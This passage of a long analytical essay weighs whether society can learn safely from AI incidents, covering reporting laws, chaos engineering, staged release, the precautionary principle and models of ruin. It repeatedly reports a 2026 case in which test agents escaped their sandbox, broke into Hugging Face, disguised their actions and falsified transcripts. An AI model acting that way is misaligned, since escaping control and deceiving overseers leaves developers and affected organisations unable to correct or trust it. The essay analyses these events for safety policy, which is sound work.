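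Legal duties could make reporting more consistent, but each law covers only some events. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Suppliers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, and less time in the most serious cases. However, the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duty also concerns products on the market, so it is a poor fit for an unreleased research model under test. A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

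California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies more directly to companies such as OpenAI. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Three of the four categories of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, none of which occurred at Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The July agents tried to disguise their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, but lawyers could still disagree about whether the case qualifies.

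OpenAI's framework for complying with both laws covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might circumvent oversight. A law that covered only released products would not have applied to the agents that led the July attack, because they came from a model OpenAI never intended to release.

Even if every company complied fully, the public would have little information to judge by. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. If a summary listed three incidents one year and six the next, readers could not tell whether AI had become more dangerous, companies had become more honest, or more companies had grown large enough for the law to apply. Most near misses would go unreported. The staff who found agents exchanging messages on 27 June would probably not have had to report it under either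 law, though a report at that point could have prevented the break-in.

### What would count as a lasting gain

The first requirement is to know the cause and confirm that the repair addresses it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full independent investigation should determine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address its root causes. METR estimates that this could take weeks or months. Its August investigation did not do this because OpenAI's repairs were outside its scope, and in October METR still had not verified the later repairs.

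A few months without a serious escape would be weak evidence of improvement. If serious escapes had been happening at random about four times a year and nothing improved, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of three months without one. The chance of a full year without one would be only about 2 per cent, so a quiet year would be stronger evidence, provided that companies were still looking as hard and running at least as many agents. By then, however, they might have replaced the models several times.

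Tracking how long escapes last would be more informative. For every escape it discovers, OpenAI could publish the time between the agent's first unauthorised access and the first alert, and between that alert and the shutdown. In July the first interval was more than eleven days. If that interval stayed below an hour through several generations of models, and outside investigators could check the records, that would be good evidence that OpenAI had kept what it learned. The records should include escapes that staff found only later, because otherwise the slowest detections would be missing.

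Society would have gained overall only if the added protection outweighed the harm. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, and more than 100 other organisations received notices about behaviour they had not agreed to. The added protection includes only what would not have come from Anthropic's earlier work, from experiments like the one in which it deliberately trained a model badly, or from a proper response to the messages OpenAI's staff saw in May.

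## Deliberate exposure: drills, fault injection and staged release

A company can learn how its systems fail by causing a small failure on purpose, at a time and on a scale it chooses. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it trained a model in environments where it could cheat, then watched it attack simulated companies. If a society can learn the same lessons from deliberate failures as from accidents, accidents are much less valuable as a source of those lessons, because the society could have learned them with less harm.

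### Breaking software on purpose

In 2008 the streaming company Netflix moved from its own data centre to computers rented from Amazon. It expected fewer interruptions, but the rented machines kept disappearing without warning. Casey Rosenthal, who later built Netflix's chaos engineering team, recalls in *What Chaos Engineering Is and Isn't* that the company responded with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen machines during working hours. Engineers then had to build services that could survive the loss of a machine. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that they came to do so routinely.

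Chaos engineering, the practice that grew out of this, means experimenting on a working system to find out whether it can withstand faults. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, illustrate it with the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching a film. An experiment has six steps:

1. Define normal behaviour. Netflix counts how many people start a video each second. The number follows a regular daily pattern and drops when customers cannot watch.

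2. Make a prediction. Here, engineers predict that people will still be able to start videos if the bookmark service fails, although they will have to find their own place in the film.

3. Inject the fault. A program picks 1 per cent of active users at random and makes every request to the bookmark service fail for them. It picks another 1 per cent as a control group.

4. Limit its reach. Experiments run only on weekdays between nine and five, when engineers are at work. All the experiments under way may affect no more than 5 per cent of the traffic in any one region.

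5. Stop if necessary. Netflix's usual monitoring data is about five minutes old, so the experiment uses a separate count that is only seconds old. If too many customers are affected, the experiment ends automatically.

6. Repair and repeat. In one experiment, engineers slowed a service by about 900 milliseconds and found that waiting requests blocked all the others. They fixed this by making the software give up sooner. Netflix changes its software hundreds of times a day, so it has to keep repeating its experiments.

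These experiments concentrate on backup arrangements because people rarely use them and so rarely discover their faults. Netflix's engineers cite a study which found that 92 per cent of catastrophic failures in the software it examined came from mishandling non-fatal errors. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes how a backup can cause such a failure. Service A normally gets its data from service B, which gets it from service C. When C becomes overloaded, B starts to return errors, so A falls back on asking C directly. This adds to the load on C, and the whole system goes down. A hospital could make the same mistake if every ward planned to telephone the same records clerk when an AI system failed.

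It is much less clear how many outages chaos engineering prevents. The 2019 paper by Basiri and colleagues lists faults that the experiments uncovered, such as badly chosen time limits and services that mattered more to the business than their owners had realised, but it does not estimate how many outages those faults would otherwise have caused. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 articles by practitioners, 32 of them from vendors' websites. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025) cites a study of one organisation and a survey by Gremlin, which sells chaos engineering tools. A better test would compare outages in similar services with and without experiments. Netflix had some of what this comparison needs when it first offered its platform, because only a few teams used it regularly, but the teams that volunteered may also have been the most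 careful.

Engineers can inject only the faults they have thought of and have the tools to imitate. A Netflix experiment showed that the system coped well when a certain service returned errors. In a real incident, however, all of that service's machines were missing from the directory other services use to find them, a failure the fault-injection tool could not simulate. Small samples can also hide a fault. If videos stop working on one rare brand of television, the total number of video starts will barely change.

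Some drills are created only after a real failure. On 24 December 2012, a fault at Amazon left Netflix's customers unable to choose videos. Netflix then created Chaos Kong, an exercise in which engineers act as though a whole region of Amazon's computers had failed and redirect its traffic elsewhere. They simulate the failure because Amazon would not switch off a region that other customers were using.

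A drill can also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter from a book on chaos engineering, points out that the 1986 Chernobyl accident began as a test of backup power for the reactor's coolant pumps. The chapter admits that some of its writers' own experiments affected more users than intended, but they were able to stop them in time, unlike the operators at Chernobyl.

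Netflix staff have disagreed about whether any of this is antifragility. Ariel Tseitlin, then the company's director of cloud solutions, used Taleb's word in a 2013 ACM Queue article and claimed that "the system becomes better the more times and ways it fails". Rosenthal rejects the comparison, arguing that antifragility means adding chaos to a system in the hope that it will grow stronger, while chaos engineering teaches people about the chaos already there. He also warns against relying on redundancy, which he says Taleb recommends. For example, NASA kept launching space shuttles with damaged seals partly because each joint had a second seal.

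Chaos Monkey does add failures, as Tseitlin says, but Rosenthal is right that the computers do not strengthen themselves. Engineers have to study each result and rewrite the software. The practice therefore gives some support to the growth claim, with people making the repairs. It gives little support to the variability claim, since most of Netflix's safety rules exist to keep the failures small.

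A hospital could borrow the method to prepare for the failure of its AI scribe. It might predict that a clinic can see 90 per cent of its usual patients without the scribe, then test this by switching the scribe off in one clinic for two hours on a quiet morning, and switching it back on if the queue grows too long. If the clinic saw only 60 per cent, the hospital would learn, before a real failure, that it needed a better backup plan. But the drill would not show whether the scribe had been adding false entries to records, because the scribe would be off.

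### Weakened doses of misinformation

Psychologists have tried a similar approach on the public. In the 1960s William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to a virus after a vaccine. A psychological "inoculation" warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example and explains what is wrong with it.

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested five short videos meant to inoculate viewers against misinformation. Each video covered a trick common in misinformation, such as scapegoating or presenting two choices as the only ones, and used harmless examples, including a line from a *Star Wars* film. In six randomised experiments with about 6,500 participants, people who watched an inoculation video recognised the trick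 better than those who watched an unrelated video.

The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, they asked some of the people who had seen an advertisement, and a control group who had not, to identify the trick in a headline. More than 22,000 people answered, and those who had seen a video were about five percentage points more likely to be right. That is a useful gain for a cheap advertisement, but the YouTube test did not measure whether people later believed or shared fewer falsehoods.

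The protection fades. In 2021 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published three experiments on *Bad News*, a game in which players pretend to spread fake news. The protection lasted at least three months when the researchers kept testing the players, but without those tests it was no longer significant after two months. The tests seem to have worked as boosters. Maertens and colleagues' *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) reported five further experiments with more than 11,000 people. Protection from text and video inoculations could last a month, while protection from the game faded faster. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson made the protection last longer.

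Critics have questioned whether the games teach people to tell true from false at all. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They separated two things that the original analyses had mixed together: the ability to tell real news from fake, and a general tendency to call news fake. For example, a player might reject six of ten fake headlines and two of ten real ones before the game, then eight of the fake ones and four of the real ones afterwards. She catches more fakes only because she has become more suspicious of all headlines, and by the standard measure her ability to tell real from fake has not changed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found this pattern when the real and fake headlines were comparable.

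Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025) later pooled 33 inoculation experiments, using the same kind of method, and got a more favourable result. They found that inoculation, on average, improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable news and did not simply make them more suspicious. Two of the team had also worked on the 2022 videos, so an independent replication would be valuable. Both analyses may be right, since the first covered two games and the second covered a wider range of treatments.

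This research supports a narrow form of the growth claim, in which a weak dose of manipulation, given with an explanation, makes people slightly better at resisting the same trick for a few weeks. Real misinformation comes without the explanation. Someone who is fooled by an AI-generated video of a politician has received a full dose and learned nothing from it. Even if she later finds out it was fake, she may conclude that no video can be trusted, which would be the general suspicion that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe.

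### Learning by releasing

AI developers expose the public on a much larger scale. Under iterative deployment, a company releases a series of increasingly capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI tried an early form of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. It released the smallest version in February and held back the largest until November, while it and others looked for signs of misuse.

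OpenAI has made the best-known case for the approach. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the company needed "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". His main reasons were that a developer cannot foresee in the laboratory everything people will do with a model, and that a gradual transition gives citizens, companies and governments time to adapt and write rules.

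OpenAI restated the argument in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It had once imagined artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, as a sudden leap. In that case, lessons from today's weaker systems might be of limited use, and the best preparation would be to treat those systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expected a continuous series of improvements, in which people would learn from each system how to make the next one safe. It said it might still have to restrict some future systems to trusted users or controlled settings.

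An OpenAI update from April 2025 shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its standard tests and a small trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It promised to treat such problems as a reason to block future releases. Public use taught the company about a problem that its tests had missed, but it might have learned about the problem from its own testers.

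OpenAI could withdraw that update because the model ran on its own computers. A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded or stolen. Even a model that the developer can switch off may have lasting effects. A hospital that has replaced its typists with an AI scribe can't rehire them the same afternoon the scribe is switched off. Withdrawing the flattering update also didn't undo what people had done on its advice during those three days.

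Consent is a further problem. Netflix does not ask its customers before it makes their bookmarks fail, and the *Principles of Chaos Engineering* allow some short-term harm to customers as long as engineers contain it. Few people would object to losing their place in a film. An AI release can harm people more seriously, including some who have never used the product. A pensioner who receives a convincing scam message has not agreed to take part in the test and cannot opt out of it.

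The lesson may also come too late. Suppose a developer releases a new model every four months, takes four months to discover a new kind of misuse, and needs three more to build a safeguard. The safeguard for the first model is ready in month seven, when the second has been in use for three months and the third is a month away. If each model brings a new kind of misuse, every safeguard will be ready only after the next model has been released. Iterative deployment works only if developers learn faster than they release models, and competition pushes them to release sooner.

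The size of each step also matters. A developer chooses when to release a model and to whom, but may not know how much more capable it is until people use it. GPT-2 caused little visible harm, so people learned little from its staged release about the harm that far more capable models might do. Keeping a model in the laboratory does not eliminate the risk, since OpenAI's agents reached real systems during a test in July 2026.

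These objections are reasons to make releases more like Netflix's experiments, not to save up improvements for one large release, which would give society a bigger shock and less practice. A developer could begin with a small group of users who have agreed to take part, publish what it expects to happen, and state in advance what level of harm would make it withdraw the model. It could then delay the next release until the safeguards from the last one were working.

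### Training AI on trouble

Jin and Lee want developers to keep exposing AI systems to rare and difficult events after release. They distrust any claim that a model has passed "the" robustness test, because attackers adapt. They note that people often find ways round a language model's safeguards within days of an update. Their proposals include tests that change as attackers learn and a shared register of AI flaws like the one for ordinary software. For tests that are possible only in live use, they want the users' consent and a fallback.

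Their definition of antifragility differs from Taleb's. It uses the robustness gap, the value that people lose by acting on a distorted picture of the world. Each time a community of researchers and developers updates its picture, the gap may change. If Δ(t) is the gap after update t, the average over T updates is

R(T) = [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)] / T

Jin and Lee call the system antifragile if this average falls over time, and fragile if it rises. The definition does not require that stress cause the improvement, so a system that improved for other reasons would also qualify. The average can also keep falling after the system starts to get worse. If the gaps are 10, 2, 2, 2 and 3, the average falls from 4 to 3.8 at the last update, although the gap has grown from 2 to 3.

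*Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) had used a definition closer to the mathematics of curved responses. It is based on regret, which is how much more a decision-maker lost than it would have lost by making the best choice at each moment. A system is antifragile if its regret grows less than proportionally with the amount of change in its environment. For example, regret might equal the square root of the amount of change, so that 100 units of change cause a regret of 10 and 400 units cause a regret of 20. Such a system copes better than one whose regret quadruples, but it still does worse than it would in a stable world. Jin acknowledges that known mathematical limits rule out even this slower growth when changes are completely unpredictable, and hopes that real environments have patterns a system can learn.

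Jin and Lee argue for a research programme and report no experiments. Their paper gives developers a sensible goal and a way to measure progress in a simulated world, where developers can calculate the best course of action because they built the world. Developers can also copy a model and let the copy fail repeatedly without losing the original. A government can't calculate the best course of action for a country in this way, or test failures on a copy of it. The part of the scheme most like a society is the community that updates its picture of the world, and Jin and Lee expect lasting disagreement about AI's risks to keep that community's gap from closing.

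*When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez, 2026) describes an experiment on how groups of AI agents respond to stress. Researchers at the Spanish bank Santander's AI Lab gave language models 50 requests to assess a bank's risks, then made ten harder versions of each request by adding contradictions, excess detail, ambiguous references and outdated figures. They compared five arrangements, including a single agent, a team of specialists, a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, and three independent analysts whose answers another agent combined. An automatic judge scored every answer for qualities such as coherence and the handling of contradictions.

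All five arrangements did worse on the harder requests, with scores falling by between 32 and 35 per cent. The single agent's average score fell from 0.83 to 0.57, and the three analysts' from 0.84 to 0.54.

The researchers nevertheless classified all five as "antifragility-compatible". They knew how much of each kind of stress they had put into every request, and they estimated from the judge's scores how much stress each answer seemed to reflect. The estimates were more spread out than the real doses. The variances of the four kinds of stress added up to about 0.19 for the real doses and between 0.26 and 0.28 for the estimates. The researchers argue that varied reactions could give a future learning system something to learn from. The three analysts had both the largest fall in quality and the largest increase in spread.

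A wider spread is a weak sign of antifragility because it is not a benefit, and it may not even be a reaction to stress. The researchers' statistical model explained slightly less than half of the variation in the judge's scores, and random variation in the rest could widen the estimates by itself. De la Chica and colleagues say that their agents did not improve and had no means of learning from the harder requests. They directly measured only fragility, in one field and with one automatic judge.

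Even a clear positive result would reveal little about a society. Hospitals that react differently to an AI failure gain from the differences only if they find out which reaction worked and copy it, and the experiment left out that step.

### What each method exposes, and to whom

Testers usually have to give up some control or safety to make a test more realistic:

| Method | Control of the dose | Can people reverse it? | Realism | Who is exposed |
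|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test of a model in simulation | High | Yes, by restoring an earlier copy | Depends on the simulation | Nobody outside, if the sandbox holds |
| Inoculation video | High | Little to reverse, and the effect fades | Low, since the examples are harmless | Viewers |
| Hospital drill without AI | High | Yes, by switching the AI back on | Fairly high for a short failure | Staff and some patients |
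| Fault injection in a live service | High, unless the fault spreads | Usually, by stopping the experiment | High for the faults engineers can imitate | A small sample of customers |
| Staged release of a model on the developer's computers | Partial, since users decide what to do with it | The release, but not the harm already done | High | Users and the people they affect |
| Release of a downloadable model | Almost none after release | No | High | Potentially anyone |

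The methods work best in sequence. When Netflix introduced a new program for causing failures, according to ACM Queue, engineers first ran it in a test environment and fixed any problems that would have affected customers. They then used it on live services, starting with those whose teams had opted in. An AI developer could likewise begin in simulation, continue with a few consenting hospitals, and make the model widely available only after those hospitals had practised working without it. Each stage would catch some faults while few people were exposed to them.

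Deliberate exposure is a poor guide to very large failures, because tests have to be small to be safe. When one clinic works without its AI scribe for two hours, it can borrow a clerk from the clinic next door. If every hospital in a region lost its AI systems for a week, there would be no clerks to borrow and nowhere to send the patients. Several hospitals could rehearse part of this by switching off their systems on the same morning, but they would have to stop well before a real failure would become a disaster.

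## When one exposure can be the last

Trial and error works only if people survive their errors. Netflix could switch off a machine, see what broke and try again the next day, but a ruined society cannot apply what it learned. Whether a society can safely learn from AI incidents therefore depends on how likely any of them is to end in ruin, and on whether that likelihood falls as people learn.

### Why a good average can hide ruin

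A hypothetical company takes the same gamble every year. It has a 99 per cent chance of growing by 10 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of going bankrupt for good, so on average it grows by 8.9 per cent a year. After a century, its average size is about 5,000 times what it was at the start, but it has only a 37 per cent chance of still existing. The average is high because a company that survived would be nearly 14,000 times its original size.

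An investor with a small stake in each of a thousand such companies would get close to the average if the companies gambled independently, but someone who owned just one would probably end up with nothing. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb argues that people should ignore an average across many separate cases unless it also describes what happens to one case over time. He also ranks losses by severity, from a person's death, to the death of everyone she knows, to the death of the whole ecosystem. A country can spread the burden of one hospital's failure across its other hospitals, but humanity has no other planets with which to share the loss of this one.

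### Where precaution replaces trial and error

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, try to define when people should not learn by trying. Under their principle, an action that might severely harm health or the environment worldwide should not go ahead until the people proposing it show with near-certainty that it is safe.

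The principle depends on a distinction between local harm, which stays where it starts, and systemic harm, which spreads through connections. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car may die, but her mistake does not make other pedestrians do the same, and some of them may become more careful. The financial crisis of 2008, by contrast, spread from bank to bank. Taleb and colleagues reserve the principle for systemic harm that is irreversible and has thick tails, so that one event can outweigh all the others put together. For other harm, they accept ordinary cost-benefit comparisons, and they welcome trial and error because "local failure serves as information for improvement".

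They apply the distinction to two technologies. A nuclear accident can devastate a region, but they think a limited number of reactors doesn't threaten the whole world, so governments can weigh the harms and benefits. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread too far to be recalled. Many biologists reject their view of the crops, but one can do so and still accept the distinction.

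The paper does not discuss AI, but its distinction is easy to apply. A single hospital that tries an AI scribe risks local harm. A faulty update to a scribe that many hospitals share would do systemic harm, but the country would recover, so systemic harm does not always mean ruin. A downloadable model that could help someone start a deadly pandemic comes much closer to the cases the principle is meant for, because nobody could recall either the model or the virus.

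Taleb and colleagues also reject a good record as proof of safety. People usually prepare for a disaster after they have had one, but nobody can prepare after extinction. Even a long run without disaster is weak evidence about a small risk. If the world came through 30 releases of powerful AI models without ruin, the risk per release could still be as high as about 9.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence.

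Their remedy is mostly to take things away. They prefer to contain failures with barriers or stop the dangerous activity, because a clever fix can create new dangers, as OpenAI's training against malicious instructions may have done.

### The barbell

Taleb wants people to take some risks, and in *Antifragile* he recommends doing so with a "barbell", named after the bar with a weight at each end and nothing in the middle. His example is an investor who keeps 90 per cent of her money in cash and puts 10 per cent into very risky securities. She can lose no more than a tenth of her money, but she could gain a great deal. With everything in medium-risk securities, she could lose it all if someone had misjudged the risk. The barbell meets Taleb and West's requirement that losses have a limit, as long as the cash is safe.

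However, the limit applies to only one round. If the investor loses the risky tenth every year and replaces it from her cash, she will have about 12 per cent of her money left after twenty years. She can afford small bets only if some of them pay off or she eventually stops making them.

A country could follow the same pattern with AI by being very strict about anything that might lead to ruin, such as letting AI agents control nuclear weapons, and relaxed about scribes, tutors and translation. Keeping the two categories separate is difficult. An investor's risky shares cannot take money out of her bank account, but a general-purpose model that transcribes appointments may also be able to attack a computer network. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began as an internal test.

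### Objections to the principle

Inaction can also end in ruin. In *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2019), Alan Forrester draws on the physicist David Deutsch to argue that existing knowledge may contain errors capable of destroying civilisation. People can correct such errors only by inventing and criticising new ideas, so blocking inventions is dangerous too. Forrester also doubts that nature's long record makes it safe, since the Black Death, which involved no genetic engineering, killed between 30 and 60 per cent of Europe's population.

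Other critics make a similar point about farming. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' website, argues that banning genetically modified crops would make farmers rely more on other technologies that may be riskier. The Genetic Literacy Project, which campaigns for biotechnology, carries a complaint that Taleb is running an experiment without a control group, because he never measures the risk of going without the crops.

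An invented example shows how whether AI raises or lowers the chance of ruin can depend on the period considered. Suppose natural pandemics give humanity a 0.2 per cent chance of ruin each year. Advanced AI would halve that risk but add a risk of 0.3 per cent a year for the first ten years. Over ten years, the chance of ruin is about 2 per cent without AI and 4 per cent with it. Over a hundred years, it is about 18 per cent without AI and 12 per cent with it. But if the added risk lasted the whole century, the chance of ruin with AI would be about 33 per cent. The case for going ahead therefore depends on the claim that the added risk will fall.

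Taleb and colleagues answer the critics by comparing growing modified crops to prevent famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they say that hunger has simpler remedies. This is persuasive where a simpler remedy exists. Delay also has the advantage that people can end it if it proves too harmful, whereas they cannot undo ruin. But where both choices carry a risk of ruin and there is no third, the principle gives no basis for choosing between them.

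Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite loss because it is permanent, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But a 1 per cent chance and a 10 per cent chance of ruin then both have an infinite expected loss, so they look equally bad. A commenter on a blog post by the statistician Gelman (2015) argued that if the future has a finite value, ruin is a finite loss too, however large. Analysts could then compare dangerous options in the usual way, though they would have to estimate the value of humanity's whole future.

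The principle also applies only to a "suspected" risk, and people can suspect almost anything. Gelman is wary of arguments about "the burden of proof", but he agrees that risks that strike everyone at once should be treated differently from car crashes. For AI, much of the debate would shift from how likely ruin is to whether the danger is plausible enough for the principle to apply.

### An illustration of learning against growth

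Taleb and colleagues write that anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. This is true if the risk stays the same, but it may not be if people learn from each exposure and make the next one safer. The model below illustrates the difference with invented numbers, which are not estimates of the risk from AI.

Each exposure could be the release of a new AI model. The first has a 1 per cent chance of causing ruin. If the risk stays at that level, 37 per cent of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰) survive 100 exposures, the same share as for the gambling company.

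Now suppose that people learn enough from each exposure to cut the next risk by 10 per cent. The second exposure has a risk of 0.9 per cent, the third 0.81 per cent, and so on. Even over an endless series of exposures, the risks add up to only 10 per cent. About 90 per cent of runs survive 100 exposures, and nearly all of those would survive any number more, so repeated risk does not make ruin inevitable in this case.

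AI models also become more capable between exposures. If this raises the risk by 20 per cent each time while learning cuts it by 10 per cent, the risk is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so it grows by 8 per cent per exposure despite the learning. By the thirtieth exposure the risk has reached 9.3 per cent, and only about 31 per cent of runs have survived.

In general, let g be the growth in risk between exposures and a the share of the risk that learning removes. The next risk is then

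pₙ₊₁ = pₙ(1 + g)(1 − a)

The risk falls only if (1 + g)(1 − a) is less than 1, which means that

a > g / (1 + g)

If growth adds 20 per cent to the risk, learning has to remove more than 16.7 per cent of the new total for the risk to fall, and if growth doubles the risk, learning has to remove more than half. If the two balance exactly, the risk stays constant and ruin is certain in the end.

| Risk removed by learning | Risk added by growth | Survive 30 exposures | Survive 100 exposures | Survive indefinitely |
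|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 74% | 37% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 20% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| 17% | 20% | 75% | 44% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% | 84% | 78% | 78% |

In the fourth row, learning outpaces growth, but at 17 per cent the risk still falls so slowly that most runs end in ruin before it becomes negligible. The model's assumption that the risk can keep falling towards zero is also optimistic. If some part of the risk never fell, ruin would again be certain eventually.

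### How fast the two sides move

METR measures AI models' progress by "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model can be expected to complete half the time. It does not measure how long the model can work alone. In January, METR (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

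METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar pace in hacking. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. A few months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they were the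 start of a faster trend.

These measurements are least certain for the most capable models. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but with a range from 5 to 66.

Most of the tests also use tasks that a computer can mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete grew far more slowly than METR's chart suggests. The risk may be growing more slowly than the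 headline figures if the most dangerous uses of AI require judgement, but AISI's figures may be the better guide if those uses mostly require hacking.

AI development may be speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a METR estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

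In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez worries that each faster round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build the next. In the illustration, if capability grew twice as fast between exposures, each exposure would add 44 per cent to the risk instead of 20, and learning would have to remove more than 31 per cent instead of 17.

Institutions respond at very different speeds. OpenAI rebuilt its software store within two days in July, but the repair soon failed. Security repairs that depend on several organisations take longer, and laws usually take longer still. The table gives four examples. Its last column shows the share of the risk that each safeguard would have to remove to bring the risk back to its starting level if, hypothetically, the risk had doubled every four months while people prepared the safeguard.

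| Response | Approximate time | Share of the risk it would have to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Brotli's developers release a repair that they had already written | 7 months | 70% |
| California's SB 53, from its introduction to taking effect | 12 months | 88% |
| The US Oil Pollution Act, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill | 17 months | 95% |
| The EU AI Act, from entering into force to its main high-risk rules | 40 months | 99.9% |

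Technical standards can delay the laws that rely on them. In 2023, the European Commission asked for standards to accompany the AI Act, but the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. A law can still help before it takes effect if companies prepare early. One that applies to every future model may keep working as models improve. Rules written in advance, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit on unexplained alerts, work fastest.

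The calculation assumes that a model that can work through tasks twice as long is twice as likely to cause ruin, which nobody has established. The risk might barely change for years and then jump when models can do the last difficult step in making a biological weapon. Better models also help defenders, as AISI points out, so some gains in capability could reduce the risk.

The other quantities in the model are just as uncertain. Nobody knows the starting risk or how many exposures there are, since an AI system may run in thousands of places at once and an internal test can also be an exposure. Researchers can count the changes that companies make after an incident, but they can't yet measure what share of the risk of ruin those changes remove. The evidence on speed is therefore a reason to worry that learning is too slow, especially where it depends on legislation, but it isn't enough to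 determine whether the condition holds.

### Whether small and large harms share their causes

In the model so far, a lesson from a small incident reduces the whole risk of ruin. Suppose instead that half of the initial 1 per cent risk comes from causes that small incidents can reveal, such as badly configured sandboxes, and half from causes that they cannot. Learning cuts the first half by 10 per cent per exposure and leaves the second half unchanged. With no growth in capability, about 58 per cent of runs survive 100 exposures, compared with 90 per cent when learning reduces the whole risk. Faster learning hardly helps, because only about 60 per cent would survive even if people removed every cause in the first half after the first incident.

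Some small and large AI harms clearly share causes, such as the escapes at OpenAI in May and July. Training that rewards cheating, which Anthropic studied in its experiment, may also be a shared cause. If a future model caused a catastrophe for that reason, today's minor cheating would have been a useful warning.

Other dangers have little in common with everyday incidents. Better checks on medical transcripts will not stop a skilled group from using a stolen model to design a virus. An AI system might also behave well while it has little power and badly once it has more, in which case its small failures would not reveal the problem. Sometimes the size of the event causes the harm, as when an extreme storm overwhelmed Malmö's sewers.

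Nobody has measured how much of the risk from AI falls into each group, and it cannot be worked out from the record of incidents, which contains no case of ruin to compare with the small failures. Developers could still assess each repair by listing the ways their models might cause an irreversible disaster and checking which of them the repair would have blocked or slowed. A repair to an AI scribe that blocks or slows none of them may still be well worth making for the patients' sake, but it leaves the chance of ruin at the next release unchanged.

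## Who pays for the lesson, and when the argument becomes an excuse

When an AI incident leads to better protection, the benefit often goes to people other than those it harmed. If a cyberattack delays a patient's operation, that patient gains little from the repairs other hospitals make the following month. The overall result can look good even though one group was harmed and another benefited.

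### Rival lessons from one break-in

People were already arguing about whether AI incidents could be useful before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In 2021 Mario Herger, a technology researcher, predicted that people would take AI safety seriously only after an "AI Pearl Harbour" that killed thousands or led to the theft of hundreds of billions of euros. In *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety*, Cuthbertson also interviewed Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database and hopes that a record of smaller incidents will make such a lesson unnecessary.

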